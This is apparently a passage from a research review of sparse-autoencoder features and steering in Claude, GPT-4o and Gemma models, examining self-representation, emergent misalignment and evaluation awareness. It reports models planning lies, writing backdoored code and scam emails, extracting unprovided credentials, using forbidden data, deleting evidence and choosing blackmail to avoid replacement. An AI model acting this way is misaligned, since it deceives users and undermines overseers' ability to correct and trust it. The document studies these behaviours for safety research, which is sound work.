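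They then gave the model a personality questionnaire and 12 short scenarios, such as deciding whether to report a colleague's error for personal advantage. Both were scored from 1 to 5, with higher scores for darker answers.

| Steering | Questionnaire | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.56 | 1.38 |
| Features chosen by label | 2.96 | 1.33 |
| Features chosen by comparison | 3.31 | 2.15 |

The features chosen by label made the model describe itself as a worse character but did not worsen its choices in the scenarios. On a set of moral dilemmas, however, the same features raised the share of harmful options the model endorsed from 20 percent to about half. Steering the comparison features in the supposedly kinder direction also raised it, to nearly 40 percent, so almost any disturbance may affect the model's answers to these dilemmas. Each condition had only five trials. Even so, the results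 are a reason not to predict a model's conduct from its steered self-description, especially when researchers have picked the features by their labels.

### Which of the four claims the experiments support

The Claude experiments support the claim that the model has generic concepts. The evidence is clearest for the bridge, where the feature's top passages match the effect of clamping it. The experiments also show that clamping a feature can change what the model says about itself. But none of them establishes that the model was already applying the concept to itself, which the third claim requires.

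The assistant feature comes closest, because it is active in ordinary chats and suppressing it changed who the model said it was. The internal-conflict feature was also active before anyone steered it, but it could represent a dilemma facing any speaker. Berg and colleagues do not report whether Llama's deception features were active before being suppressed. If they were inactive, suppressing them would have added an unusual signal rather than removed a normal one.

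None of the experiments tests the fourth claim in a way that bears on shutdown, because they measured statements. Even the choices in Berg and Lulla's scenarios were ratings on a written scale. To test the second and third claims together, researchers could clamp Claude's assistant feature to zero and ask both "Who are you?" and "Who is Alexa?", then repeat this with unrelated features. If clamping the assistant feature changed only the answer about Claude, and clamping the other features changed neither answer, that would be fairly strong evidence that the model uses the assistant feature to represent itself.

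## Experiments on features for secrecy, power-seeking and rule-breaking

A false self-description is mostly harmless. It would be more worrying if amplifying a feature made a model deceive its users or break rules. Researchers have tested this with features for secrecy, unsafe code and villainous characters. In some cases, amplifying a feature for misconduct made the model behave better.

### Steering Claude 3 Sonnet towards secrecy

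Templeton and colleagues clamped Claude 3 Sonnet's secrecy feature (1M/268551) to 5 times its maximum activation while the model wrote out its reasoning in a scratchpad. The model planned to lie to the user and keep a secret. Lying goes further than the feature's label suggests, because people can keep something private without lying.

This is a single example at a strength well outside the normal range, so it doesn't show how often the feature contributes to lies in ordinary use. It is also unclear whether the clamp gave the model a reason to deceive or only made it write like somebody with a secret. A similar doubt applies to a feature for backdoors, which are hidden ways into a computer system. When the researchers clamped this feature, the model wrote code with a backdoor, but it also added helpful comments and used variable names like "socket_backdoor", which a programmer trying to hide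 a backdoor would not do. The clamp apparently led the model to write code involving backdoors without adding any intention to conceal them.

Steering can also override a refusal. Claude 3 Sonnet normally declined to write an email asking someone to send the user money. With the scam-email feature set to 10 times its maximum activation, it wrote an urgent request for $1,000,000.

Most of the features related to power have only a label. Templeton and colleagues discuss five features for deception, power and manipulation as a group. They write that these features seem to produce the matching behavior, but they describe an output only for secrecy.

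| Feature in Claude 3 Sonnet | Published steering result |
|---|---|
| Secrecy (1M/268551) | A plan to lie, at 5 times the maximum |
| Self-improving AI (34M/18151534) | A statement that steering worked, without the output or the strength |
| Influence and manipulation (34M/21750411) | Only the general statement about all five |
| Treacherous turns (34M/29589962) | Only the general statement about all five |
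| Biding time (34M/24580545) | Only the general statement about all five |
| The seven features listed under "power-seeking" | None |

We therefore don't know what the model would do if somebody turned up its feature for the desire to seize power (34M/25933056). It might only produce text about power, as it produced text about the Golden Gate Bridge when the feature for the bridge was turned up.

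### Seven concepts chosen because the features worked

The statement about self-improving AI comes from the comparison between SAE features and contrastive vectors. Templeton and colleagues chose seven concepts for which steering with the feature had worked and one or two examples with and without the concept had been enough to find the feature. They built each vector from those examples, using the model's activity at the last token, and tuned its strength by hand.

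The vectors matched the features only for gender bias and agreement. They failed for secrecy, self-improving AI, sycophancy, code errors and making methamphetamine. The comparison could not have favored the vectors, because the researchers had left out every concept on which feature steering failed.

| | Vector worked | Vector failed |
|---|---|---|
| Feature worked | 2 | 5 |
| Feature failed | Not tested | Not tested |

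We can't tell which method is better from the five concepts on which only the feature worked, because nobody looked for concepts on which only the vector worked. Suppose each method works on half of all concepts, independently of the other. If we pick seven concepts on which the features work, the vectors will work on 3.5 of them on average, but on two or fewer about 23 percent of the time, so two equally good methods could easily produce this result.

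The condition about examples probably helped the vectors a little, since a concept that one or two examples can pick out should be easier to capture in a vector. The experiment shows that a feature can work where a quickly built vector doesn't, but it leaves the secrecy result without independent support. If a vector built in a different way had also made the model plan a lie, we could be more confident that the model's concept of secrecy was responsible.

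### Opposite effects of an unsafe-code feature

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a more surprising result about the session in which the model searched for credentials that nobody had given it. The user had asked for a signed code change, and the model eventually tried to extract access tokens from the memory of a running process.

Anthropic had the model continue this transcript many times while steering it with a feature for "unsafe and risky code". A language model judged how often the steered model persisted with the search. Steering in either direction made it persist less often, but in different ways.

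| Steering | What the model did instead of searching |
|---|---|
| Suppressing the feature | Pursued the task by ordinary means, without considering the search |
| Amplifying the feature | Stopped, called the task unsafe and often refused to go on |

In some other settings, moderate amplification made the misaligned action more common, and stronger amplification made it less common because the model refused.

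Anthropic's explanation is that such features represent both the idea of the unsafe action and disapproval of it. A small push makes the idea more prominent, so the model is more likely to act on it. A large push also triggers the disapproval, which can lead to a refusal.

A simple model shows how this could produce both patterns. Let $q(s)$ be the probability that the model considers the action at steering strength $s$, and $r(s)$ the probability that it then refuses. If it acts whenever it considers the action and does not refuse, the probability of the action is

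$$p(s) = q(s)\left[1 - r(s)\right]$$

Both $q$ and $r$ increase with $s$. With made-up values, a model that seldom considers the action without steering might behave as follows.

| Steering | $q$ | $r$ | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| None | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| Moderate positive | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Strong positive | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The action becomes more common and then less common. In the credentials session, the model may already have been very likely to consider the search. If $q$ starts at 0.90, amplification can barely raise it and mainly increases refusals. With $r$ rising from 0.05 to 0.50 and $q$ from 0.90 to 0.95, $p$ falls from 0.86 to 0.48.

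As further evidence for the disapproval, Anthropic compared the feature's direction with its vectors for emotions. The ten most similar were all for unpleasant, agitated emotions, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". This fits the explanation, but the similarity is small. The top three each had a cosine of 0.13 with the feature, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. That is probably more than chance, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.016, but less than 2 percent of the feature direction's squared length lies along any one of these vectors. Vectors for hatred, disgust and rage are also likely to resemble each other, so the ten matches are not ten separate pieces of evidence.

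Another possible explanation is that any strong disturbance would interrupt a long and unusual search for credentials. The refusals are evidence against this, because they specifically described the task as unsafe and began well before steering made the model's output incoherent. The effect of suppression is harder to distinguish from that of a general disturbance. Steering the same transcript with unrelated features would show which explanation is right, but Anthropic does not describe doing this.

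If the dual-role explanation is right, turning off a "bad" feature may not make a model safer. It helped in the credentials session because the model stopped considering the search. But a model might take the same action for another reason, such as a user insisting that it finish the task. Without the feature, it could do so without representing the action as unsafe, and would then lack the disapproval that might have made it refuse. This remains a prediction, because Anthropic has not published a case in which suppressing this feature made misconduct more common.

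The result also makes it harder to check labels by steering. A researcher who tried only strong amplification on the credentials session might conclude that the feature represented caution. In Claude 3 Sonnet, amplifying the unsafe-code feature led to unsafe code. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say why their results differed, including the model, the task and the units of strength.

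### Calm, frustration and caution

Anthropic found simpler effects in a separate experiment on destructive actions. The researchers cut off real transcripts just before the action and had an earlier version of Mythos Preview continue them while steering it with emotion vectors, SAE features or persona vectors (contrastive vectors for personality traits). Three groups had reliable effects, and all three consisted of emotion or persona vectors.

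| Vectors | Deliberation before acting | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions, such as peaceful and relaxed | Less | More |
| Negative emotions, such as frustration and paranoia | More | Fewer |
| Careful personalities, such as perfectionist and cautious | More | Fewer |

These vectors apparently work by changing whether the model deliberates before it acts, whereas the unsafe-code feature concerns the action itself. The results for negative emotions show that they can restrain the model, which makes the dual-role explanation more plausible.

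However, Anthropic reports each effect as the rate under positive steering minus the rate under negative steering. This measure works well when the two directions have opposite effects, but the unsafe-code feature reduced the credential search in both directions. If the two reductions were equal, the difference would be zero and the feature would seem to have no effect. Some SAE features may have looked unreliable for this reason.

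### How OpenAI found a "toxic persona" in GPT-4o

Turning up a single feature can also make a model give malicious answers on many topics. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied this in OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They were trying to explain emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model malicious in general. For example, after training on wrong car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make quick money.

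The researchers fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code or of wrong advice in one of eight fields, including health and law. They measured misalignment as the percentage of answers to 44 questions that a grader model rated 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of evil. To find the features responsible, they used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model.

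1. Record each feature's average activation on the 44 questions before and after fine-tuning.
2. Rank the features by how much they rose, averaged over nine misaligned models, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Steer the original GPT-4o with each of these at a fixed strength, and keep the 40 that cause the most misalignment.
4. Adjust the strength for each of the 40 so that at most 10 percent of answers are incoherent, and keep the ten with the strongest effects.

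The most powerful was feature 10, numbered for its place in the ranking. In web text, the passages that activate it most strongly are mainly quotations from morally questionable characters, including wartime pilots joking about shooting at crowds. In chat data, it is most active on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions), especially those that ask the model to play an unrestricted character. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm.

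Adding the feature's direction made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made their answers less misaligned. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), this almost completely corrected the model trained on insecure code, but only partly corrected the one trained on bad legal advice.

Subtracting the features is more informative than adding them. The researchers picked the ten features because adding them could make GPT-4o misaligned, so that effect is unsurprising. In the fine-tuned models, the toxic persona feature had become more active without any steering, and suppressing it improved their behavior, which is good evidence that the feature contributes to the misconduct.

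Wang and colleagues also tested why training would strengthen the feature. Amplifying it in the original model raised the probability the model assigned to the wrong answers in every bad-advice dataset, and lowered the probability of the correct answers in almost all the good-advice datasets. Training on bad advice therefore directly favors the feature, and because the feature also affects answers on other topics, the model becomes worse in general.

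The feature may give early warning of misalignment. It became substantially more active when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. It was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks. That model also scored zero on the 44 questions, but in other tests such training made models more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

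Later work found the same pattern outside OpenAI. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared features before and after such training in four open-weight models. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent in aligned models and returned misaligned models to nearly their original rates. The researchers also searched a million web documents for likely sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

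### Whether the steered model wanted power as an AI

Some of GPT-4o's steered answers were about power. When asked for one wish, the model replied, "I wish for unlimited control over the lives of all people." When asked to design a religion, it proposed one based on power over others.

But these answers don't mention that the speaker is an AI. Wang and colleagues describe the style as that of a comically evil character, and some details suit a human villain better than a machine. When asked how it would change history, the model generated an answer about making a fortune from furs in colonial North America. Nothing in the printed examples concerns computing power, escape from OpenAI's control or shutdown.

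The misalignment score is also a poor measure of power-seeking. Only five of the 44 questions are about power, and the grader's instructions exclude harmless wishes for power in reply to a leading question. A model could therefore express a harmless wish for more power in reply to every leading question and still score zero. However, the grader does count unprompted wishes for power, such as wanting to take over the world when asked about dinner guests.

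Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. This suggests that the desire for control is only one part of the toxic persona, and that some training data brings out that part more than other data does.

The fine-tuned models sometimes applied a persona to themselves. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, by rewarding wrong answers. The original model had reminded itself that it was answering as ChatGPT, but the retrained model sometimes reasoned that it should answer as a "bad boy persona" or as "AntiGPT". This is closer to self-reference than the wish for unlimited control, but it concerns which character to play rather than what might happen to the system itself.

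### An assistant feature that protects against misalignment

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* also used this method to examine the 1,000 features whose activity fell most after training on bad advice. The feature that fell furthest was closely connected with the model's own role. Restoring it brought the misalignment score below 1 percent in all the misaligned models, with less than 1 percent of answers incoherent.

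OpenAI calls this the "assistant persona" feature. It is most active on the marker that opens each of the assistant's messages, and slightly active on the name "ChatGPT" in the system prompt and the word "you" in the user's message. The researchers had the model answer the same questions once as the assistant and once as a user. Among the features that were more active in the assistant's answers, this one ranked ninth.

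OpenAI held the questions constant and changed the speaker, a control that the 2024 self-question test on Claude lacked. The result shows that the feature depends partly on who is speaking. The feature could still represent any helpful adviser, since its top passages are explanatory web pages and OpenAI does not report a comparison with another AI assistant.

Suppressing this feature in the original GPT-4o caused only limited misalignment, so OpenAI describes it as protective. The toxic persona feature, by contrast, can push the model toward or away from misalignment. A safety team that looked only for features to turn off would have missed the protective feature, even though restoring it was the most effective correction OpenAI found among the features whose activation had fallen.

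### Tracing misaligned answers to features

Comparing a model before and after training has two weaknesses. It requires a well-behaved earlier version, and the features that change most need not be the ones that cause the behavior. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, instead estimate how much each feature contributed to a particular answer. Their formula for feature $i$ at token $t$ is

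$$\delta_{i,t} = -\left(\mathbf{g}_t \cdot \mathbf{d}_i\right)\left[\left(\mathbf{a}_t - \bar{\mathbf{a}}\right)\cdot \mathbf{d}_i\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{a}_t$ is the model's activation vector, $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$ is its average over many prompts, and $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the feature's direction. The gradient $\mathbf{g}_t$ measures how the answer's loss changes with small changes in the activations. The loss is lower when the answer is more probable, so a feature scores highly if it is unusually active and its activity makes the answer more likely.

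Suppose moving one unit along a feature's direction lowers the loss by 0.2, and the feature's activity is 3 units above average. Then $\delta = -(-0.2)(3) = 0.6$. Resetting the activity to its average would raise the loss by about 0.6, making the answer $e^{-0.6} \approx 0.55$ times as probable. This estimate is good only if the gradient stays nearly constant over those 3 units. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found that attribution scores had a correlation of about 0.81 with the measured effects of removing features, far higher than activation alone did.

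Dupre la Tour and Mossing calculated the scores for pairs of answers to the same prompt, one misaligned and one acceptable, and subtracted one answer's scores from the other's. This cancels much of what the two answers have in common. They used 35 pairs from a model trained on wrong health information and 148 from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs inappropriately. In both cases, the top 100 features by attribution included more that could steer the behavior than the top 100 by change in activity did.

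The same feature ranked first in both cases. Steering with it raised misalignment by 53 percent and inappropriate endorsement by 40 percent. These are presumably percentage points, at least for misalignment, since the model showed no misalignment before steering. The passages that activate the feature most strongly are heated political arguments, and the words it most promotes include "outrage" and "screaming". Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature.

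A feature for an inflammatory style can thus produce answers that a grader rates as evil, even if it represents no particular goal. An extreme style might also explain some wishes for unlimited control, because a character who always speaks in extremes will probably make an extreme wish. Researchers could check this by asking the steered model questions to which an extreme answer is harmless, such as how much garlic to put in a soup. If those answers were just as extreme, the feature would be better described as exaggeration than as a desire for power.

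## Evidence from scenarios in which a model faces shutdown

If a model has a concept of its own shutdown, that concept should matter most when it faces shutdown. Researchers test this with fictional scenarios. In the best-known one, the model works as an AI assistant at a company and reads the staff's email. It learns that the company plans to replace it, and that the chief technology officer, who could prevent this, is having an affair. The model can accept the decision, argue against it, or threaten to reveal the affair.

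Anthropic introduced the scenario with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Every frontier model it tested, including models from OpenAI and Google, was surprisingly likely to choose blackmail. By September 2025, the behavior had almost disappeared in Anthropic's newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which acted deceptively only twice on about 52,000 prompts from an expanded set of such scenarios.

### Whether the blackmail is about survival

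Self-preservation sometimes appears in a model's written reasoning as a reason for the blackmail. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested how much such statements affect the outcome in four open-weight reasoning models. They took 20 pieces of written reasoning that ended in blackmail from each model. At each sentence, they had the model write the rest of the reasoning again 100 times. They compared the outcomes when the sentence was present with the outcomes when its content never reappeared.

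They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the outcomes are equally probable in both cases:

$$D = \sum_k p'_k \ln\frac{p'_k}{p_k}$$

Here $p_k$ and $p'_k$ are the probabilities of outcome $k$ with and without the sentence. For sentences about self-preservation, the divergence was only about 0.001 to 0.003. If the only outcomes were blackmail and no blackmail, a divergence of 0.003 would correspond to a change in the probability of blackmail from 50 percent to about 54 percent. Sentences in which the model planned the threat had larger effects. Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements about survival are mostly rationalizations.

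However, the emails stay in the prompt when a sentence is removed from the reasoning, so the model can still read that the company will replace it, and may represent this without writing about it. The experiment is good evidence that stated concern for survival has little effect on these models' behavior, but it can't rule out an unstated concern. Researchers need to examine the activations to look for that.

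### What a feature for the model's own shutdown would have to do

Researchers could write four versions of this scenario that differ only in the company's plan, to distinguish a concept of shutdown that the model applies to itself from a generic one.

| The company's plan | Generic feature for AI shutdown | Feature for the model's own shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the model | Active | Active |
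| Replace another AI agent | Active | Much less active |
| Dismiss an employee | Inactive | Inactive |
| Keep everything as it is | Inactive | Inactive |

Suppressing a feature for the model's own shutdown should also change what the model does, mainly in the first version. Let $p$ be the blackmail rate without steering and $p'$ the rate with the feature suppressed. The part of the effect that is specific to the model's own replacement is

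$$E = \left(p_{\text{own}} - p'_{\text{own}}\right) - \left(p_{\text{other}} - p'_{\text{other}}\right)$$

Suppose suppressing the feature lowers the blackmail rate from 40 to 10 percent when the model faces replacement, and from 30 to 28 percent when the other agent faces it. Then $E$, the difference between the two drops, is 28 percentage points. This would be strong evidence that the feature represents a concept the model applies to itself, if suppressing unrelated features had no such effect. If the second rate fell from 30 to 5 percent instead, $E$ would be only 5 points, and the feature would more likely represent the shutdown of AI systems in general.

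This works only if the model also has a reason to protect the other agent, such as a shared task. Otherwise it would have no motive for blackmail in the second version, so suppression could not lower the blackmail rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorts to blackmail in any version, which creates the same problem, so researchers would need an older model or an early training snapshot that still does.

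Nobody appears to have published this full comparison for a Claude model. Anthropic has instead studied features that are active because the scenario looks fake.

### Features that grew while Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes what the company believes was the first audit of a frontier model's internal activity before release. The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot from post-training and checked that it worked about as well on other snapshots. They then compared an early snapshot with the final model on several sets of prompts, and ranked features by how much their average activation per token had risen. These are the top ten for the blackmail scenarios, with shortened labels.

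| Rank | Feature |
|---|---|
| 1 | Machine-generated text |
| 2 | Rationalism and AI safety |
| 3 | Formal text and conversation formatting |
| 4 | Sexual role-play |
| 5 | Fake or suspicious content |
| 6 | Business email |
| 7 | Fictional content and entities |
| 8 | Enthusiasm in positive writing |
| 9 | Personal storytelling in conversations with an AI |
| 10 | Personal narratives with constraints |

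No label mentions shutdown, replacement or death, and none did in the 2024 lists for Claude 3 Sonnet. But ranking features by how much their activation changed would miss a shutdown feature that was already strongly active in the early snapshot and stayed that way.

Anthropic focused on four of these features. The one for fake or suspicious content (462980) is active on false statements and made-up terms, and makes words like "fraud" more likely. The others are for fictional content (1016802), machine-generated text (528235), and the rationalist movement and AI safety (909609), which is active on text about websites such as LessWrong. All four were active at the start of a blackmail prompt, before the model had written anything, so the model's remarks about being tested can't explain that activity. Those remarks could explain part of the ranking, though, because the averages for the blackmail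 scenarios included the model's responses.

The AI safety feature is the most closely related of the four to shutdown. People who write about AI safety often discuss systems that resist being switched off, and also discuss this scenario. The feature could therefore be active because the emails resemble that literature, whether or not the model represents itself as being under threat.

A feature for AI self-reflection (130244) showed the largest drop in activity on questions that asked for the model's opinions about itself, people and society. Anthropic suggests that post-training may have made the model less inclined to answer questions about itself reflectively. A feature for jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs (885177) also became less active on the tests for misconduct, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the model's alignment had improved.

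### What happened when Anthropic suppressed the features

Anthropic steered the model away from 14 vectors, one at a time, to learn whether recognizing a test affected the model's behavior. Ten were SAE features: the four above and six others with labels such as "living in a simulation or dream" and "lessons or tests from fate or God". The other four were contrastive vectors, built from pairs of statements such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The researchers applied the steering at every token, gave all the SAE vectors the same length, and adjusted the strength by hand to get visible effects without garbled output.

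| Test | Unsteered responses that mention a test | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots (100 prompts) | More than 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the vector |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The honeypots are artificial scenarios that give the model an opportunity to misbehave. Suppressing any of the 14 vectors made the model mention testing much less often in these scenarios. For most vectors, the model took misaligned actions on 0 to 5 percent of prompts. The rate reached 8 to 9 percent for the most effective, still below the roughly 11 percent for unsteered Claude Sonnet 4.

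As a control, the researchers steered with ten random SAE features of the same length. These reduced talk of testing by less and produced no misaligned actions. If each random feature was run on all 100 prompts, that is zero in 1,000 trials, and the true rate under random steering is probably below 0.3 percent. At 0.3 percent, 100 prompts would have about a 26 percent chance of producing at least one misaligned action, so a vector that produced only one is weak evidence. Eight or nine misaligned actions in 100 prompts would be extremely unlikely at that rate.

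Anthropic also suppressed the vectors during automated behavioral audits, in which another model acts out long scenarios with Claude and scores its conduct. Suppressing either the fake-content feature or the vector for fictional versus real scenarios increased several kinds of concerning behavior, clearly more than suppressing random features did. In one audit, the steered model used user data labeled "DO NOT USE" for training and wrote that this broke the rules.

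The researchers also sampled 1,000 responses without steering from an earlier snapshot, ten for each honeypot. Among responses that did not mention testing, the four features' activity predicted misconduct better than chance, but only weakly. The features may thus contribute to the model's normal behavior, but they explain little of its variation.

### Replacement in the honeypots

Some honeypots put the model's own position at stake. In one, a company will replace the assistant with a system named ARIA unless revenue reaches $12 million. Revenue is $200,000 short, and the assistant is able to falsify the records. In another, the assistant has shared company techniques with students, and an upcoming compliance scan may expose this. The unsteered model refused to delete the evidence, saying in part that doing so would put "self-preservation over honest operation". When the vector that contrasts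 testing with ordinary conversation was suppressed, the model did its routine tasks and then deleted the files.

The steered model never discussed its reasons for the deletion, which looks like self-protection. Anthropic suggests that the model may have taken every available action without considering the ethics, or that the steering may have damaged its reasoning. In the audits, too, the increase in misconduct came mainly from the model going along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios rather than pursuing its own goals.

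Suppressing the features for fakeness increased misconduct in these scenarios, whereas suppressing a feature that promoted self-preservation should reduce it. The fakeness features seem to restrain the model, perhaps because, as Anthropic proposes, recognizing a test reminds it of its ethical principles. Anthropic reports only combined rates for honeypots that threaten the assistant's position and those that don't. Separate rates would show whether the restraint is related to self-preservation.

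Another experiment in the same card connects the model's position with its suspicion of a test. Anthropic exaggerated the differences between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 by changing the scores, or logits, that determine the next token:

$$z_{\text{amplified}} = z_{\text{new}} + \alpha\left(z_{\text{new}} - z_{\text{old}}\right)$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives Sonnet 4.5, and setting $\alpha = 1$ doubles every difference between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4. In one honeypot, a board was deciding whether to split up the assistant's monitoring system. Sonnet 4.5 responded as if the situation were real. The amplified model wrote that the scenario seemed designed to pressure it over "a decision about my own operational future". It described the board's decision as being about itself and cited the pressure as a sign that the scenario was artificial.

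### The blackmail scenario in Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic does not report suppressing Sonnet 4.5's features on the blackmail scenarios themselves. It ran a similar experiment two months later on Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic had removed environments that resembled honeypots from Opus 4.5's training, hoping to make the model less focused on tests. This helped only partly, and by the end of training Opus 4.5 mentioned testing about as often as Sonnet 4.5 did.

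The researchers found features among the roughly 3 million in an SAE, mainly by comparing transcripts in which a model knew it was being tested with transcripts in which it did not. They also built contrastive vectors. They then steered against each feature and vector at the middle layer, with a strength of 0.25 times the average activation norm there.

Steering with some of the vectors made blackmail slightly more common, while steering with random features did not. Rates of research sabotage and of framing someone for crimes, measured in two related tests, did not change. In the behavioral audits, random features also increased misconduct somewhat, so part of the effect there was due to steering in general.

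This is the closest published test of SAE features on the blackmail scenario in a production Claude model, and its result has at least two explanations. The model might care somewhat about being replaced but hold back when it suspects a test. Or steering might make it more willing to take any action the scenario suggests, regardless of who benefits. If steering increased blackmail by the same amount when the company was replacing a different AI agent, the model's concern for its own survival would not be needed to explain the result.

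In its investigations of deception and evaluation awareness in Opus 4.5, Anthropic names features for prompt injection, fake explanations and holding back one's true thoughts, among others. It labels none of the features it names as concerning shutdown, replacement, deprecation or death. Anthropic no longer treats the blackmail scenario as a main source of evidence about risk, because models often recognize it as a test.

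### Unstated awareness of shutdown tests

A model may internally represent a scenario as a test without saying so. Anthropic measured this in Claude Mythos Preview with an activation verbalizer and a contrastive vector rather than SAE features. After removing audits in which the scenario or system prompt mentioned testing, Anthropic applied the verbalizer at the start of each model turn, and a grader checked its output for descriptions such as "This appears to be a simulated AI safety evaluation".

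| Unit | Result |
|---|---|
| Turns in audits | 83.0% showed no awareness of a test, 9.4% were ambiguous, and 7.6% showed awareness, mostly unstated |
| Conversation branches in audits | 71.3% showed no unstated awareness |
| Complete audit transcripts | A majority contained some awareness |
| Turns in real Claude Code sessions | About 0.3% showed unstated awareness (7 of about 2,700, in 465 transcripts) |

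The figures differ so much partly because they use different units. If each turn independently had a 7.6 percent chance of showing awareness, about 27 percent of four-turn conversations would show it at least once. Complete transcripts can contain several branches, and some end with a "debrief" that discusses the test openly.

In several versions of the model, unstated awareness was especially common in certain scenarios, including those about self-preservation in the face of shutdown, those that gave the model great autonomy in high-stakes situations, and those in which it came across unethical or dangerous information. Anthropic gives no separate percentage for shutdown. It saw no obvious difference between the model's alignment scores in these scenarios and in others.

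This suggests that the model associates the prospect of shutdown with being tested. That would make sense, because most detailed stories in which an AI agent learns it will be replaced and finds an easy way to prevent that probably come from people studying AI. But the verbalizer, a version of Mythos Preview, may have learned the same association. The contrastive vector provides only limited support, because its readings correlated weakly with the verbalizer's.

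The control is also incomplete. In the Claude Code transcripts, the verbalizer rarely describes ordinary programming sessions as tests, but those sessions presumably seldom concern shutdown. Anthropic acknowledges that false signs of test awareness might be more common in high-stakes deployments. Researchers could check this with real conversations in which customers tell the model they will soon switch to another product. If the verbalizer described those conversations as tests too, the topic of replacement would be enough to produce the description.

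A similar problem affects questions about the model's nature. In a long conversation with a simulated meditator who asked about its consciousness, Mythos Preview answered as if the questions were sincere, but the verbalizer's descriptions included a "sophisticated manipulation test". In newer models, features that activate when a model is asked about itself, such as the entrapment feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, could partly reflect a suspicion of being tested.

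### Suppressing awareness in Mythos Preview

If a model conceals a drive for self-preservation when it detects testing or monitoring, weakening that detection should reveal the drive. Anthropic tested this on an early version of Mythos Preview with three contrastive vectors. The vectors contrasted agents that do and don't recognize a test, monitored and unmonitored outputs, and agents that do and don't behave differently when unobserved. The control vectors came from similarly structured sentences with harmless differences, such as whether a train had arrived at a station or left it.

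Suppressing the vectors made the model mention testing less often and moderately increased misaligned behavior overall. The largest increase was in cooperation with human misuse, while the effects on power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. Even with the vectors suppressed, the model misbehaved less than unsteered Claude Opus 4.6.

This is mild evidence against a hidden drive to avoid shutdown. It would be stronger if the researchers had shown that the steering removed suspicion in the shutdown scenarios, which were among those where suspicion was most common. Fewer mentions of testing would not show this, because much of the awareness was unstated to begin with. The steering was also weak, at a tenth of the typical activation length, because stronger steering produced strange output.

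The same difficulty would affect a future experiment on a shutdown feature. If the model treats shutdown as a sign of a test, suppressing the feature could also make the scenario seem more real. The model might then become both less concerned about its survival and less restrained, and the two effects on blackmail could cancel out. Along with the model's choices, researchers would have to measure how strongly it suspects a test, preferably with a method that doesn't rely on what it writes.

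Outside reviewers have found the evidence on self-preservation limited for more general reasons. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies on eight properties. They call self-preservation "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. No study received a high rating for how well its results would carry over to real use. They call situational awareness "weakly implausible", partly because the positive studies could not separate self-knowledge from memorization. The review covers systems up to mid-2025, so it does not settle what newer models can do.

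### SAE features for self-preservation in open models

Google has published SAEs for its Gemma models, so anyone can study SAE features in them. One researcher used these SAEs to examine how models respond to the wish to survive. The two prompts in each of 280 pairs differed only in whether the subject was a human or an AI, and the researcher measured whether the model was more likely to continue with words like "natural" or words like "dangerous". All the models tested, including Gemma, shifted towards words like "dangerous" when the subject was an AI.

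In Gemma 3 12B, the feature with the strongest effect on this difference between humans and AIs, feature 2511, was active when an AI spoke, even if it only said hello, and almost inactive when an AI processed data. Suppressing it removed up to 96 percent of the difference. It also moved the model towards communicating instead of blackmailing in all ten blackmail scenarios with written options.

The study has serious weaknesses, most of which the researcher lists. The feature responds to several things, the researcher chose the lists of positive and negative words, and steering made longer answers less coherent. When asked to complete a sentence about what an AI that fears deletion should do, the steered model answered that the AI should be deleted. The study also compared AIs with humans, so it shows how Gemma judges AI systems that speak but doesn't show whether Gemma has a concept of its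 own shutdown.

Even finding suitable features is error-prone. *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025) includes a prompt that asks a language model whether a feature is related to "survival instinct", given the feature's description and top tokens. The prompt defines survival instinct as willingness to be turned off or modified, which is nearly the opposite of the phrase's usual meaning. The model would therefore select features for either accepting or resisting shutdown, depending on whether it followed the definition or relied on the name.

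*selectively reducing eval awareness and murder in gemma 3*, a study of Gemma 3 27B, uses a more careful search method. Its author looked for features for the intent to murder using ten pairs of sentences, each pair in a different language. One pair contrasted unplugging someone's life support with unplugging their console. Features that distinguish all ten pairs are unlikely to represent a particular word, grammar or language. The author found features for evaluation awareness the same way, and they were more active on scenarios the author had judged less realistic beforehand.

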